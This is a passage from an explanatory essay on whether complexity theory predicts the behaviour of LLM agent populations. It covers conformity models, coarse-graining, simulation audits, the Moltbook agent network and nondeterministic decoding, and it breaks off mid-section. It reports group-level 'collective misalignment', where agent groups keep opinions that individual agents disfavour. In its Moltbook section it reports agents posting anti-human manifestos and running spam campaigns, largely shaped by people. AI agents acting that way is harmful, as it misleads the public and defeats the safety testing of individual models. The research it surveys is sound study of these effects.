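One objection to this view applies even if the agents are measured perfectly. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) argued that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them or do an equally long calculation. He called this computational irreducibility. Most successful predictions in physics are shortcuts. For example, if a pattern repeats every seven steps, dividing one million by seven and taking the remainder gives its state at step one million. A shortcut has to be computationally more sophisticated than the process it replaces, and Wolfram thought that no physical process could be more sophisticated in this way than a general-purpose computer. If a system can itself act as such a computer, no general shortcut for it exists.

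Wolfram distinguishes irreducibility from chaos in *A New Kind of Science*. Forecasts of a chaotic system fail because nobody knows its starting point exactly. An irreducible system would be impractical to forecast even from an exactly known starting point, because the calculation takes almost as many steps as the system itself.

Wolfram's main examples were cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, which all update at once. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Under some rules the row soon stops changing or repeats itself, while under others its patterns look random. With the right starting row, rule 110 can carry out any calculation that a computer can.

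A network of agents that write and run programs can act as a computer too, so the argument applies to it. For instance, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so none can tell whether agents running an arbitrary program will ever finish.

But Wolfram acknowledged at the end of his 1985 paper that some questions about irreducible systems may have simpler answers. He later wrote in *Can AI Solve Science?* that such systems always contain infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility". The physicists' case depends on whether the questions people ask about agents fall into these pockets.

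### Prediction in coarse outline

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such pockets in Wolfram's 256 rules. They divided the row of cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell that kept only some of its information, and searched for a new rule that the coarser cells would follow. This method, called coarse-graining, works only if running the original system and then coarsening it always gives the same result as coarsening it first and then running the new rule.

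Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which was black only when all three were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. Large black regions therefore shrink from their edges at a constant rate until they disappear. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how long such a region will last, even if there is no shortcut for the individual cells.

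Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which is known to be irreducible. One coarse-graining of rule 110 records only whether a block of five cells reads white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the forecast that it will be absent after the first step is correct but almost useless. Another only reduces 64 possible states to 63. They found no coarse-graining for the other 16 rules and did not know whether more computing power would have helped. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that a coarse description becomes almost certain to exist as the blocks get larger.

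This answers the objection of principle well, because a system can be irreducible in detail but predictable in outline. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) also concluded that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability. However, the features that can be predicted may not be the ones anybody wants to know about. Israeli and Goldenfeld were free to try different ways of discarding information until one worked. Someone running a network of agents has a particular question, such as how many will adopt a bad plan, and needs to find out by experiment whether the answer can be predicted.

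### From one agent's answers to a group's majority

Granovetter could calculate the size of a riot from each person's threshold for joining, but he had to assume the thresholds because nobody can test the same person in a hundred different crowds. Researchers can run this test on a software agent. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) ran it on ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

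The researchers showed an agent a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the opinion each one supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The opinions were just the letters k and z, which the researchers swapped at random to cancel out any preference for one letter. The prompt did not tell the agent to agree with anyone. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds and could not see its own previous choice.

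A single number, the margin *m*, describes the state of the group. It is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, so a split of 75 to 25 gives *m* = 0.5. By asking the same question many times at different margins, De Marzo and colleagues measured the agent's response function, the probability *P*(*m*) that it picks the first opinion. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against slim majorities, they could fit the results closely with

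*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 through 0. The models differ only in β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a large β almost always follows even a slight majority.

The last step is to solve for the group. Count the first opinion as +1 and the second as −1, so that the average over all agents is *m*. An agent that picks the first opinion with probability *P* has an average score of *P* − (1 − *P*), or 2*P* − 1, which equals tanh(β*m*). Each time a randomly chosen agent reconsiders, an old opinion with an average score of *m* gives way to a new one with an average score of tanh(β*m*). The margin therefore changes, on average, at the rate

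rate of change of *m* = tanh(β*m*) − *m*

where one unit of time is long enough for each agent to reconsider once on average. The group settles when the two terms are equal:

*m* = tanh(β*m*)

This is a mean-field theory, and it suits the experiment unusually well because every agent reads the full list and so actually responds to the average. The equation also appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the average of the others. In a magnet, β is high when the temperature is low.

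An even split, *m* = 0, always solves the equation, but whether the group stays there depends on β. Suppose 100 agents are split 55 to 45, so *m* = 0.1. If β is 0.9, an agent that reconsiders picks the majority opinion with a probability of 54.5%. This is below the majority's current 55%, so the majority shrinks. The same happens at every other margin, because the curve tanh(β*m*) has a slope of β at the centre and flattens away from it, so the even split is the only solution at this β.

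If β is 1.2, the probability is 56%, and the majority grows until its margin reaches about 0.66, a split of 83 to 17. It stops there because tanh(1.2 × 0.66) is also about 0.66. In the matching solution at −0.66, the other opinion wins. A lasting majority requires β to be greater than 1, and researchers can find this tipping point without running a group. An increase from 0.9 to 1.2 would be a modest change in each agent's habits, but it turns a group that always drifts back to an even split into one that settles on a majority.

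### How large a group can agree

De Marzo and colleagues wanted to know when groups become unanimous, which is harder than keeping a majority. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about *e*^(−2β). A group of *N* agents will therefore contain about *N* × *e*^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and this number falls to one when

β = ½ ln *N*

The time needed to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of *N* above this threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold will never become unanimous in practice. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In 20 runs with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus became unanimous every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did, although each agent had about ten chances to reconsider.

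Large groups face a second difficulty, because for most models β falls as the list of agents gets longer. A group's critical size is where the falling β meets the rising threshold. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) gives the same figures for the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026. De Marzo and colleagues compared these critical sizes with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. The comparison is loose, since people don't usually reach agreement by reading a list of everyone's votes.

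All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement on newer models and found no limit for several of them, but defined the critical size differently, as the point where β falls below 1 and the group can no longer keep a majority.

| Model | Largest group that becomes unanimous (De Marzo and colleagues) | Largest group that keeps a majority (Itkin) |
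|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | about 1,600 (Llama 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 | not measured |
| DeepSeek-chat | not measured | no limit |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | not measured | no limit |

The limit on group size depends heavily on how it is defined. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 however long the list was. According to the equation, a DeepSeek group of any size will keep a majority of about 97 to 3. But the stricter test would put its limit at about 45 agents, because ½ ln *N* exceeds 1.9 in larger groups. Itkin did not claim to match the earlier numbers exactly, and he thought his method overestimated β in small groups.

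It is unclear why β falls in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues suspected a social effect, because models that ignored the majority could still identify it when asked. GPT-3.5 Turbo named the more common letter in a list of 51 about 95% of the time. Itkin thought the models were misreading the list. When he added the totals for each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, its β stopped falling. Both results make sense if models count accurately when asked to count, but estimate the totals only roughly when asked for an opinion.

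β depends on both the model and the prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt changed it for GPT-4o, and the tanh curve did not fit Llama 3 70B's response well under two of five rewordings. An engineer who changes the prompt or the group size has to measure again. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that group size also affects the outcome of naming games, in which agents try to settle on a shared name.

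### Agents with preferences

Agents usually do prefer some options to others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of real opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and tested nine models. They needed one more number, the bias *h*:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

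A positive *h* means that the agent leans towards the first opinion. The group's resting points are now the solutions of *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough, one of them is a lasting majority for the opinion that the agents do not prefer. The largest bias for which this can happen is

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For a β of 2, this comes to about 0.27. An agent with a β of 2 and a bias of 0.2 will pick the first opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly split. Yet a group of these agents that starts out heavily in favour of the second opinion will stay about 94% in favour of it. If the bias were 0.3, the group would return to the first opinion.

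De Marzo and colleagues tested this boundary on real groups of agents. For each model, they picked 20 random pairs of opinions and started ten groups with 95% of the agents holding the opinion they did not prefer. The boundary correctly separated the pairs for which groups kept that opinion from those for which they returned to the preferred one. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell on the side where groups keep the opinion they do not prefer, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a GPT model. The researchers also calculated how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, were needed to flip a group of 50, and the observed numbers clustered around the calculated ones.

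This is the best evidence for the physicists' view, because the theory correctly predicted something that the researchers had not used to fit it. The same paper also supports part of the pessimists' case, since it concludes that testing agents individually gives no guarantee about the group. An ordinary safety test is not enough to predict the group because it shows only how an agent behaves with no crowd. The calculation also rests on questions put to one agent at a time, but the response function shows how the agent behaves in front of every possible crowd, and here that was enough to predict the group.

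The test was also easy in some respects, because the agents had no memory, saw everybody's opinion and answered the same prompt in the groups as in the measurements. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that group behaviour can be calculated from measurements of single agents in a laboratory than that it can be in ordinary use, where agents see different things and remember some of them.

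### When a cheap substitute works

Itkin's main question was when predicting a group's behaviour from one agent's behaviour fails. He asks a language model a few hundred to a few thousand questions, fits a formula with two to twelve parameters to the answers, and then uses the formula in place of the model to simulate a society of any size on a laptop. The questions for his whole study cost a few dollars. Each simulated agent is a copy of one average agent, so the method can work only if the average represents the population well.

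Itkin's condition, which Israeli and Goldenfeld also used, is that running the detailed system and then averaging should give the same result as averaging first and then running the simple system. Israeli and Goldenfeld required an exact match, but Itkin estimated how large the mismatch would be. He thinks it depends mainly on what each agent sees.

If all agents see the same signal, such as a single list of trending posts, the population differs from its expected average only by chance. These differences cancel out as the population grows, and the error falls in proportion to 1/√*N*. For example, if each agent independently chooses between two options with equal probability, the share choosing the first typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points among 100 agents and by half a point among 10,000.

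If each community has its own signal, the error stops falling as the communities grow. If ten communities each see a slightly wrong version of the news, everyone in a community shares its mistake, so there are only ten independent mistakes to average, whether the communities have a hundred members or a million. The error falls as one over the square root of the number of communities. If agents see only their neighbours in a network, the error depends on the pattern of links and may grow with *N*.

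When agents see different signals, a prediction based on the average signal can be wrong even if their errors are independent and cancel out on average. If unbiased agents with a β of 2 all see a margin of 0.5, 88% of them will pick the first opinion. If half see a margin of 0 and half see a margin of 1, the average is still 0.5, but only 74% will pick it. The response curve bends, so the average response differs from the response to the average signal, and increasing *N* does not remove this difference.

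Itkin tested these predictions with a response fitted to DeepSeek's decisions as a member of a simulated household. For decisions about how much to spend, where the response was nearly a straight line, all five predictions held. For decisions about whether to work, where the response was strongly curved, two of the five failed. With independent signals, the error should have shrunk as the number of agents grew, but it stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200. Itkin then calculated that the curvature alone would cause an error of 0.018. He repeated the test on 13 sets of answers from models made by five companies, and his three main predictions held for all but the set from GPT-4o mini, a small model.

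These results show that the reasoning about averages works for response curves taken from real models. They are weaker evidence about populations of real models, because the simulated agents were Itkin's formulas. Itkin acknowledges that nobody has yet done the strongest test, which would be to fit the formula to the exact model in a published simulation and reproduce that simulation's numbers. He wrote down his predictions in advance but stored them with the results, so outsiders can't confirm which came first.

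Memory is the other part of his classification. A formula that uses only what an agent sees now will mispredict its behaviour if the agent also acts on its history. When Itkin gave DeepSeek a record of past conversations, those conversations carried 47% as much weight as the current one in changing its attitude, but the effect vanished after the first few. A formula substituted for that agent would need a short memory, while one substituted for an agent that keeps notes for months might need a much longer memory.

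### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

A substitute that is slightly wrong at each step may or may not be badly wrong after a hundred. Itkin's bound on the total error depends on two numbers. The first, ε, is the largest error that the substitute makes in a single step. The second, *L*, is the largest factor by which one step of the substitute can stretch the gap between two states of the population. After *T* steps,

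total error ≤ ε × (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*T*−1))

Each step adds a new error of up to ε, and every later step multiplies it by up to *L*. Suppose that ε is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point:

- If *L* is 0.9, the dynamics are contracting. Old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − *L*), which is 0.01.
- If *L* is 1, the dynamics are neutral. Errors simply add up, and the total can reach 0.1 after 100 steps.
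- If *L* is 2, the dynamics are expanding. The total can pass 0.1 by the seventh step.

The last case is almost the same as the earlier example of a forecast whose errors double every round, and the logarithm of *L* corresponds to the Lyapunov exponent λ. However, *L* describes the worst case while λ is a long-run average, so an *L* above 1 allows errors to grow but does not guarantee it. Physicists who calculate majorities and theorists who warn of chaos therefore agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether real populations of agents mostly shrink small errors or magnify them.

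The same population can amplify small differences while the vote is close and damp them once there is a clear majority. If agents with a β of 1.2 all choose at once in each round, a margin of *m* leads on average to a margin of tanh(1.2*m*) in the next. Each round then multiplies a small difference in the margin by 1.2 near an even split and by about 0.68 near the settled margin of 0.66. With a β of 0.9, differences shrink wherever the group starts.

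Most of the evidence for contraction comes from agents that repeatedly make one simple choice. This evidence is a poor guide to *L* for agents that spend days on a software project, where an early design decision may affect everything that follows. Researchers could estimate *L* for such a project by starting copies of it from slightly different states and measuring how fast they diverge.

### What the calculation leaves open

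Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, quotes De Marzo as saying that "a single measured number is enough to predict" how a whole group will behave. De Marzo meant the group's overall opinion in a deliberately minimal setting with two arbitrary options, no memory and nothing at stake. He also warned against treating the results as evidence that agents can work together on complex tasks.

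The theory also does not predict what a particular agent will do. In a group that has settled at 83 to 17, the best guess is that any given agent will next side with the majority, and this guess will be wrong 17% of the time. The minority's membership also keeps changing, though its size stays about the same.

The outcome of a single run is just as uncertain when a group starts near a dividing line. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested groups of 50 Gemma agents on a pair of opinions about gender and sex, starting each group with 70% of the agents holding the opinion they did not prefer. Some groups moved almost entirely to that opinion and others almost entirely to the opposite one. Researchers can calculate the odds of each result from β, *h* and the size of the group, but they have to run a particular group to learn which way it will go.

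## The view that complexity theory explains less than it seems to

Sceptics doubt that interaction between agents produces most of what a population does, which both the pessimists and the physicists assume despite disagreeing about prediction. The sceptics think that much of what people call emergent in agent populations comes from the set-up of a simulation, the people behind the agents, or ordinary design faults, and that researchers should rule these out before using complexity theory.

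### Results that are built in

EconAgent is a simulated economy in which each household is a language-model agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. It appeared to reproduce two patterns found in real economies. When unemployment is higher, output tends to be lower (Okun's law) and wages and prices tend to rise more slowly (the Phillips curve). The published correlations were −0.918 for Okun's law and −0.619 for the Phillips curve, where −1 means a perfect inverse relationship and 0 means no relationship.

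Itkin rebuilt EconAgent's economy and replaced the households' decisions about work with coin flips. The Okun correlation came out at −0.998, stronger than the published one. EconAgent calculates output almost directly from the number of households at work, and unemployment is the number not at work, so one has to fall when the other rises. This makes its Okun's law an accounting identity, a relationship that holds by definition, however households decide whether to work.

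The Phillips curve is different, because nothing in EconAgent's rules links employment directly to wages. Itkin found that the curve depends on households being more willing to work when prices are rising. When he fitted his low-compute substitute to households with that habit, the correlation was about −0.57, close to the published figure, which he had not used in the fitting. Substitutes for households without the habit produced almost no Phillips curve.

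He recommends running this check before treating any regularity as evidence about agents, and discarding the regularity if agents with no behaviour reproduce it. The results don't always support the sceptics. Random choice was enough to explain most of the crowding on the German wikis, but only because a shared list created positive feedback, and that explanation comes from complexity theory.

### Results that depend on the wording

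Even the Phillips curve depended on how the model was queried. Itkin also fitted his substitute to decisions by DeepSeek, varying the wording of the prompt and whether the model reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the correlation was −0.43 when the prompt stated inflation plainly and +0.04 when it described the same figure in dramatic language. With reasoning, it was −0.73 for the plain prompt and −0.66 for the dramatic one. Someone who had tried only the dramatic prompt without reasoning would have reported that these agents have no Phillips curve.

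Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) say in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that few researchers try more than one version of a simulation. They found that changing only the layout of the agents' character descriptions could shift cooperation by 76 percentage points in one model and by about 1 in another. They want researchers to make stronger claims only when their results hold under more such changes. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs a modest audit, mainly to show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, model or random seed. Causal claims need a more thorough audit, and advice to policymakers needs the most thorough.

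Their audit separates changes that should affect the result from those that should not. Reordering the same instructions should make no difference, so a result that depends on their order is an artefact of the implementation. Changing who is connected to whom may well make a difference, in which case the researcher should say which networks the claim holds for.

Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents, each with a fixed opinion on regulating AI, and ran every version 30 times. In the network with the fewest links between like-minded agents, 46% of interactions, weighted by frequency, were between agents on the same side. With slightly more such links at the start, the share was 54%. A researcher who tested only one of these networks could have concluded either that agents form echo chambers or the opposite, depending on the network. Putting agents from different camps in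 the best-connected positions changed the strength of the echo chamber but never removed it. The number of past events the agents could see made no significant difference.

Ye and colleagues accept that every scientific method is sensitive to something, as critics could object, but point out that researchers in other fields have developed routine ways to check for this, while those who run simulations with language models have not. They ask for fewer checks on weaker claims to address another objection, that audits take too many resources.

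Their main concern is simulations that are supposed to represent people. If the study is about the agents themselves, sensitivity to wording is a real property of the system, and an engineer who will always use one prompt may not care what happens under another. But this sensitivity still rules out general statements, such as "agents cooperate" or "agents polarise", that rest on one prompt and one model.

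### People behind the agents

Moltbook, a social network on which only software agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. A security flaw had let people post as any agent, so it was unclear who had written what. Many commentators took the posts for spontaneous collective behaviour.

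Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that wakes an agent on a schedule to read the site and perhaps post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, while a person prompting it would make the intervals less regular. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Agents with a value below 0.5 counted as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The remaining 82% of all agents had posted too little to classify.

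Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention. Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and claims of consciousness all began with irregular posters. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the middle range. But such posts became seven times rarer after a 44-hour shutdown that logged out every agent, which suggested that people had been keeping them going. The phrase "my human" came from the site's own instructions to agents. Talk of secret languages had no clear origin.

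No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Li could classify the timing of only four of the first posters. Only 15.3% of classifiable agents counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time.

The timing method also has problems. Lewis (2026) objects in *Autoreflection* that regular timing can prove automation but irregular timing does not prove human authorship. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) classified 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents as irregular, though they were plainly automated. The busiest acted almost 59,000 times, with a typical gap of about a hundredth of a second. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks of data, Moltbook told agents to check the site every half-hour instead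 of every four hours. An agent that posted at every check for two days before the change and two days after it would have a coefficient of about 1.24, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced.

Li used the shutdown to validate the method. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concluded that people had reconnected them by hand. But over the first three days the share of regular posters was 47.9%, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li explained this by saying that regular agents did not need reconnecting, which fits poorly with the first explanation because the shutdown had logged them out too.

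There is better evidence that people shaped the agents' behaviour in advance. OpenClaw agents regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and followed it, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to study the effects of changes to it. Around 1 March a new version added an instruction not to post just because it had been a while, and daily posts fell by 48%. There was no comparison group, and posting had surged only days earlier, so some of the fall may have been the surge subsiding. The concentration of posts in one community has a similarly mundane explanation. About 63% of posts went to "general", the community used in every example in the instructions, and most of the posts there were automated cryptocurrency spam.

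Zerhoudi and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that agent behaviour is "downstream of three markdown files", the site's plain-text instructions. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted through every change studied, and the researchers attribute these habits to the underlying models.

Owners also influenced how their agents behaved. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared 43 features, including topics, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owner had written no public description for the agent. The result held when Luo and colleagues removed agents that a person might have been controlling directly. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no overlap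 between the words in owners' profiles and those in their agents' profiles. Both findings can be true, since an agent may describe itself as a generic assistant and still write more about trading if its owner does.

Users interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) mostly influenced their agents by supplying material, direction and constraints, and let the agents write the individual posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the agents as closer to programmable personas than independent actors, and reports that people used the site for large spam campaigns. It is therefore well established that people influenced much of what happened on Moltbook, but much less certain that they dictated the famous posts.

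Even if a person started a theme, that would not explain why it spread, either. Li found that 91% of posts and comments on the six themes were new posts rather than replies, and took this as a sign that people were broadcasting them. But agents that read a theme in the feed and then wrote their own posts about it would produce the same pattern.

The sceptics' best evidence from Moltbook may be how little the agents responded to one another. A population whose members mostly ignore each other is a poor example of a complex adaptive system, however large it is. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, and that only 3.3% of the links between agents ran both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

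### Ordinary faults in agent teams

Teams of agents often fail for reasons a project manager would recognise. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of runs from seven toolkits for building agent teams and sorted the failures into 14 types. About 44% were faults in the design of the system, such as agents losing the conversation history or repeating steps. About 32% arose between agents, for instance when a conversation restarted for no reason. The remaining 24% came from missing or inadequate checks on the work. Changes to the design alone raised success by 9.4% in one test and 15.6% in another.

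Some faults are even more mundane and can be explained without a theory of emergence. AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, begins by asking a model to list the team members it needs in a fixed format. When *MASLab* (2025) tested it with a small Qwen model, formatting mistakes that prevented any final answer accounted for 57% of its errors on a set of mathematics problems and 53% on a general knowledge test.

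Failures between agents are harder to dismiss in this way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that forecast answers to prediction-market questions. In one case, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents passed work along a chain, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking the quality of the evidence they had received. An extra check might have prevented the second failure. The first is a collective effect of the kind Granovetter studied, although it also fits Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy as a breakdown in communication. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses the same taxonomy to argue for checks wherever one agent hands work to another, but adds that interactions can cause failures that no single component shows.

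Cemri and colleagues also studied one kind of system, in which agents share a workspace and central coordination. Such teams have little of the decentralised adaptation that complexity theory describes, so their failures unsurprisingly look like management problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of these agents' failures had no counterpart in the earlier taxonomy, and some failures in that taxonomy, such as losing a shared conversation history, could no longer occur. The proportion of failures caused by ordinary faults in a coding team is therefore a poor guide to the proportion in an open market of agents.

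### When a claim about emergence is worth making

The sceptics are right that "emergence" explains nothing by itself. Saying that Crustafarianism emerged on Moltbook adds nothing to saying that it appeared there. But complexity theory also supplies measurable quantities, such as the majority force β, the Lyapunov exponent λ and the size at which a group can no longer agree. A useful claim predicts the value of such a quantity, or at least its direction, and could turn out to be wrong.

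De Marzo and colleagues' work on agents with preferences passes this test, because the groups they ran could have contradicted their calculation. EconAgent's Okun's law specifies a quantity and has the right direction, but it fails because nothing the households did could have changed the result. EconAgent's Phillips curve passes as a prediction of direction, but it would not pass as a prediction of the exact value, which varied from one model to another even under the same prompt.

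The claim that "small changes can have large effects" is not testable, because it is consistent with any run, whether or not a small change mattered. A better version would be that ten rounds after one word of a prompt is changed, runs with the changed prompt will differ from runs with the original by more than runs with the same prompt differ from each other. Repeating the runs with both prompts could show this to be false.

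Sceptical explanations must also be testable. After any failure, someone can find an instruction that should have been clearer, so "the specification was poor" is as hard to refute as "it emerged". Cemri and colleagues offered a better test by changing the design and measuring whether the success rate rose. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests going further by using a team's design to predict, before the team runs, which type of failure is most likely.

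The same standard would make Bariach and Law's warning about unruly swarms more precise. A researcher could measure how often each agent does something harmful when tested alone, use those results to calculate the expected rate for a group, and predict that the real group's rate will be higher. If the two rates matched, there would be no swarm effect to explain.

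## Do small differences grow as agents interact?

Small differences between runs of a language-model system often grow into completely different text, and sometimes into different decisions. It is harder to show that interaction between agents causes this growth, because a model working alone also turns small differences into large ones, and interaction made some differences smaller in the experiments that measured its effect.

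### How a rounding error changes a word

The smallest of these differences are the rounding errors that vary with a server's load. Most models run on 16-bit numbers, often in BF16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, so a computer has to round anything in between. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 again gives a sum that rounds down to 1. The order of addition depends on the hardware as well as the load.

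Such errors change the model's choice only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the probability of the next word was 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". On another run of the same question, it was 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, looked for where this happens. They ran a small Qwen model on the same text twice, once alone and once in a batch of 32, and compared the model's preferred token at 32,640 positions. The token changed at 62 positions, all among the 4.3% where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. With 32-bit numbers, which are far more precise, no token changed.

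When two tokens have almost equal scores, very small changes to the input can erratically change which one a model chooses. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found that a tiny disturbance either disappears in a model's early layers or grows rapidly as it passes through them. They then adjusted the input "The capital of France is" until two tokens had almost equal scores, and varied it further by up to a hundred-millionth. The winning token differed between about 16% of neighbouring points. On a map of the results, the winning tokens were scattered, with no smooth boundary that could be used to predict the winner for a given input.

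Batch size rarely changes any given token, but an answer contains many tokens. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often batch size changed the next token in five models and found rates between 0.3% and 1.3%. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of mathematics problems was 0.48%. If each token had that chance of changing independently, a 500-token answer would stay unchanged only about 9% of the time.

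Measurements on whole answers are consistent with this. Yuan and colleagues gave mathematics problems to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With BF16, more than 90% of the answers differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% for 32-bit numbers. Du and Khan (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching between two 16-bit formats changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens.

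Companies can remove this source of variation if they accept slower service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a widely used server program. Removing the variation makes exact reruns identical but does not address small differences in the model's input.

### Divergence without any other agents

Two runs diverge quickly after the first changed token because the model is then continuing a different text in each. Chu and colleagues tracked the intermediate results that a model stores and reuses for later tokens. Before the first changed token, the gap between the two runs' stored values stayed about the same. At the changed token, it jumped to between 12 and 82 times its earlier size.

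Jaca, Török and Benedek (*Chaos in reason*, 2026) saw the same pattern when they added a tiny random disturbance to the numbers that represent a prompt. They ran a small DeepSeek model with greedy decoding and no other agents. In about 90% of pairs of runs, both runs produced identical tokens for a while, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly moved about as far apart as two texts from that model get. Jaca and colleagues regard this as a sign of chaos, but the distance grew in jumps and an exponential curve fitted it badly.

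They also limited how much of the preceding text the model could use. With a window of intermediate length, the disturbed prompt left the window before it had changed any token, and the two runs never diverged. When the window was long enough to keep the prompt, the runs eventually diverged. A small difference therefore has to stay in the window until two candidate tokens are almost equally likely if it is to make the runs diverge.

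These experiments set the standard that a study of groups has to meet. Twenty runs of a committee of agents may end up far apart only because each member is a language model that writes a lot of text.

Text can also diverge without changing the result. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, more than 90% of the answers diverged, but the share of correct answers varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. The model could probably reach the solution to most of those problems by several routes. On a set of 30 harder competition problems, the standard deviation was about nine points, though each problem in that set accounts for more than three points of the score.

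### From a changed word to a changed decision

In a committee, a changed token goes into a transcript that the other agents read. They may ignore it, correct it or build on it. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) followed this process from a single token to a final vote in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*.

Their committee had five agents, all running on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The agents spent 20 rounds discussing which of three options a country should use to finance universal health coverage. On each turn, an agent added an argument to the transcript, along with a line of numbers giving its preference for each option. With greedy decoding and a fixed set-up, the researchers could replay a whole discussion and get exactly the same tokens.

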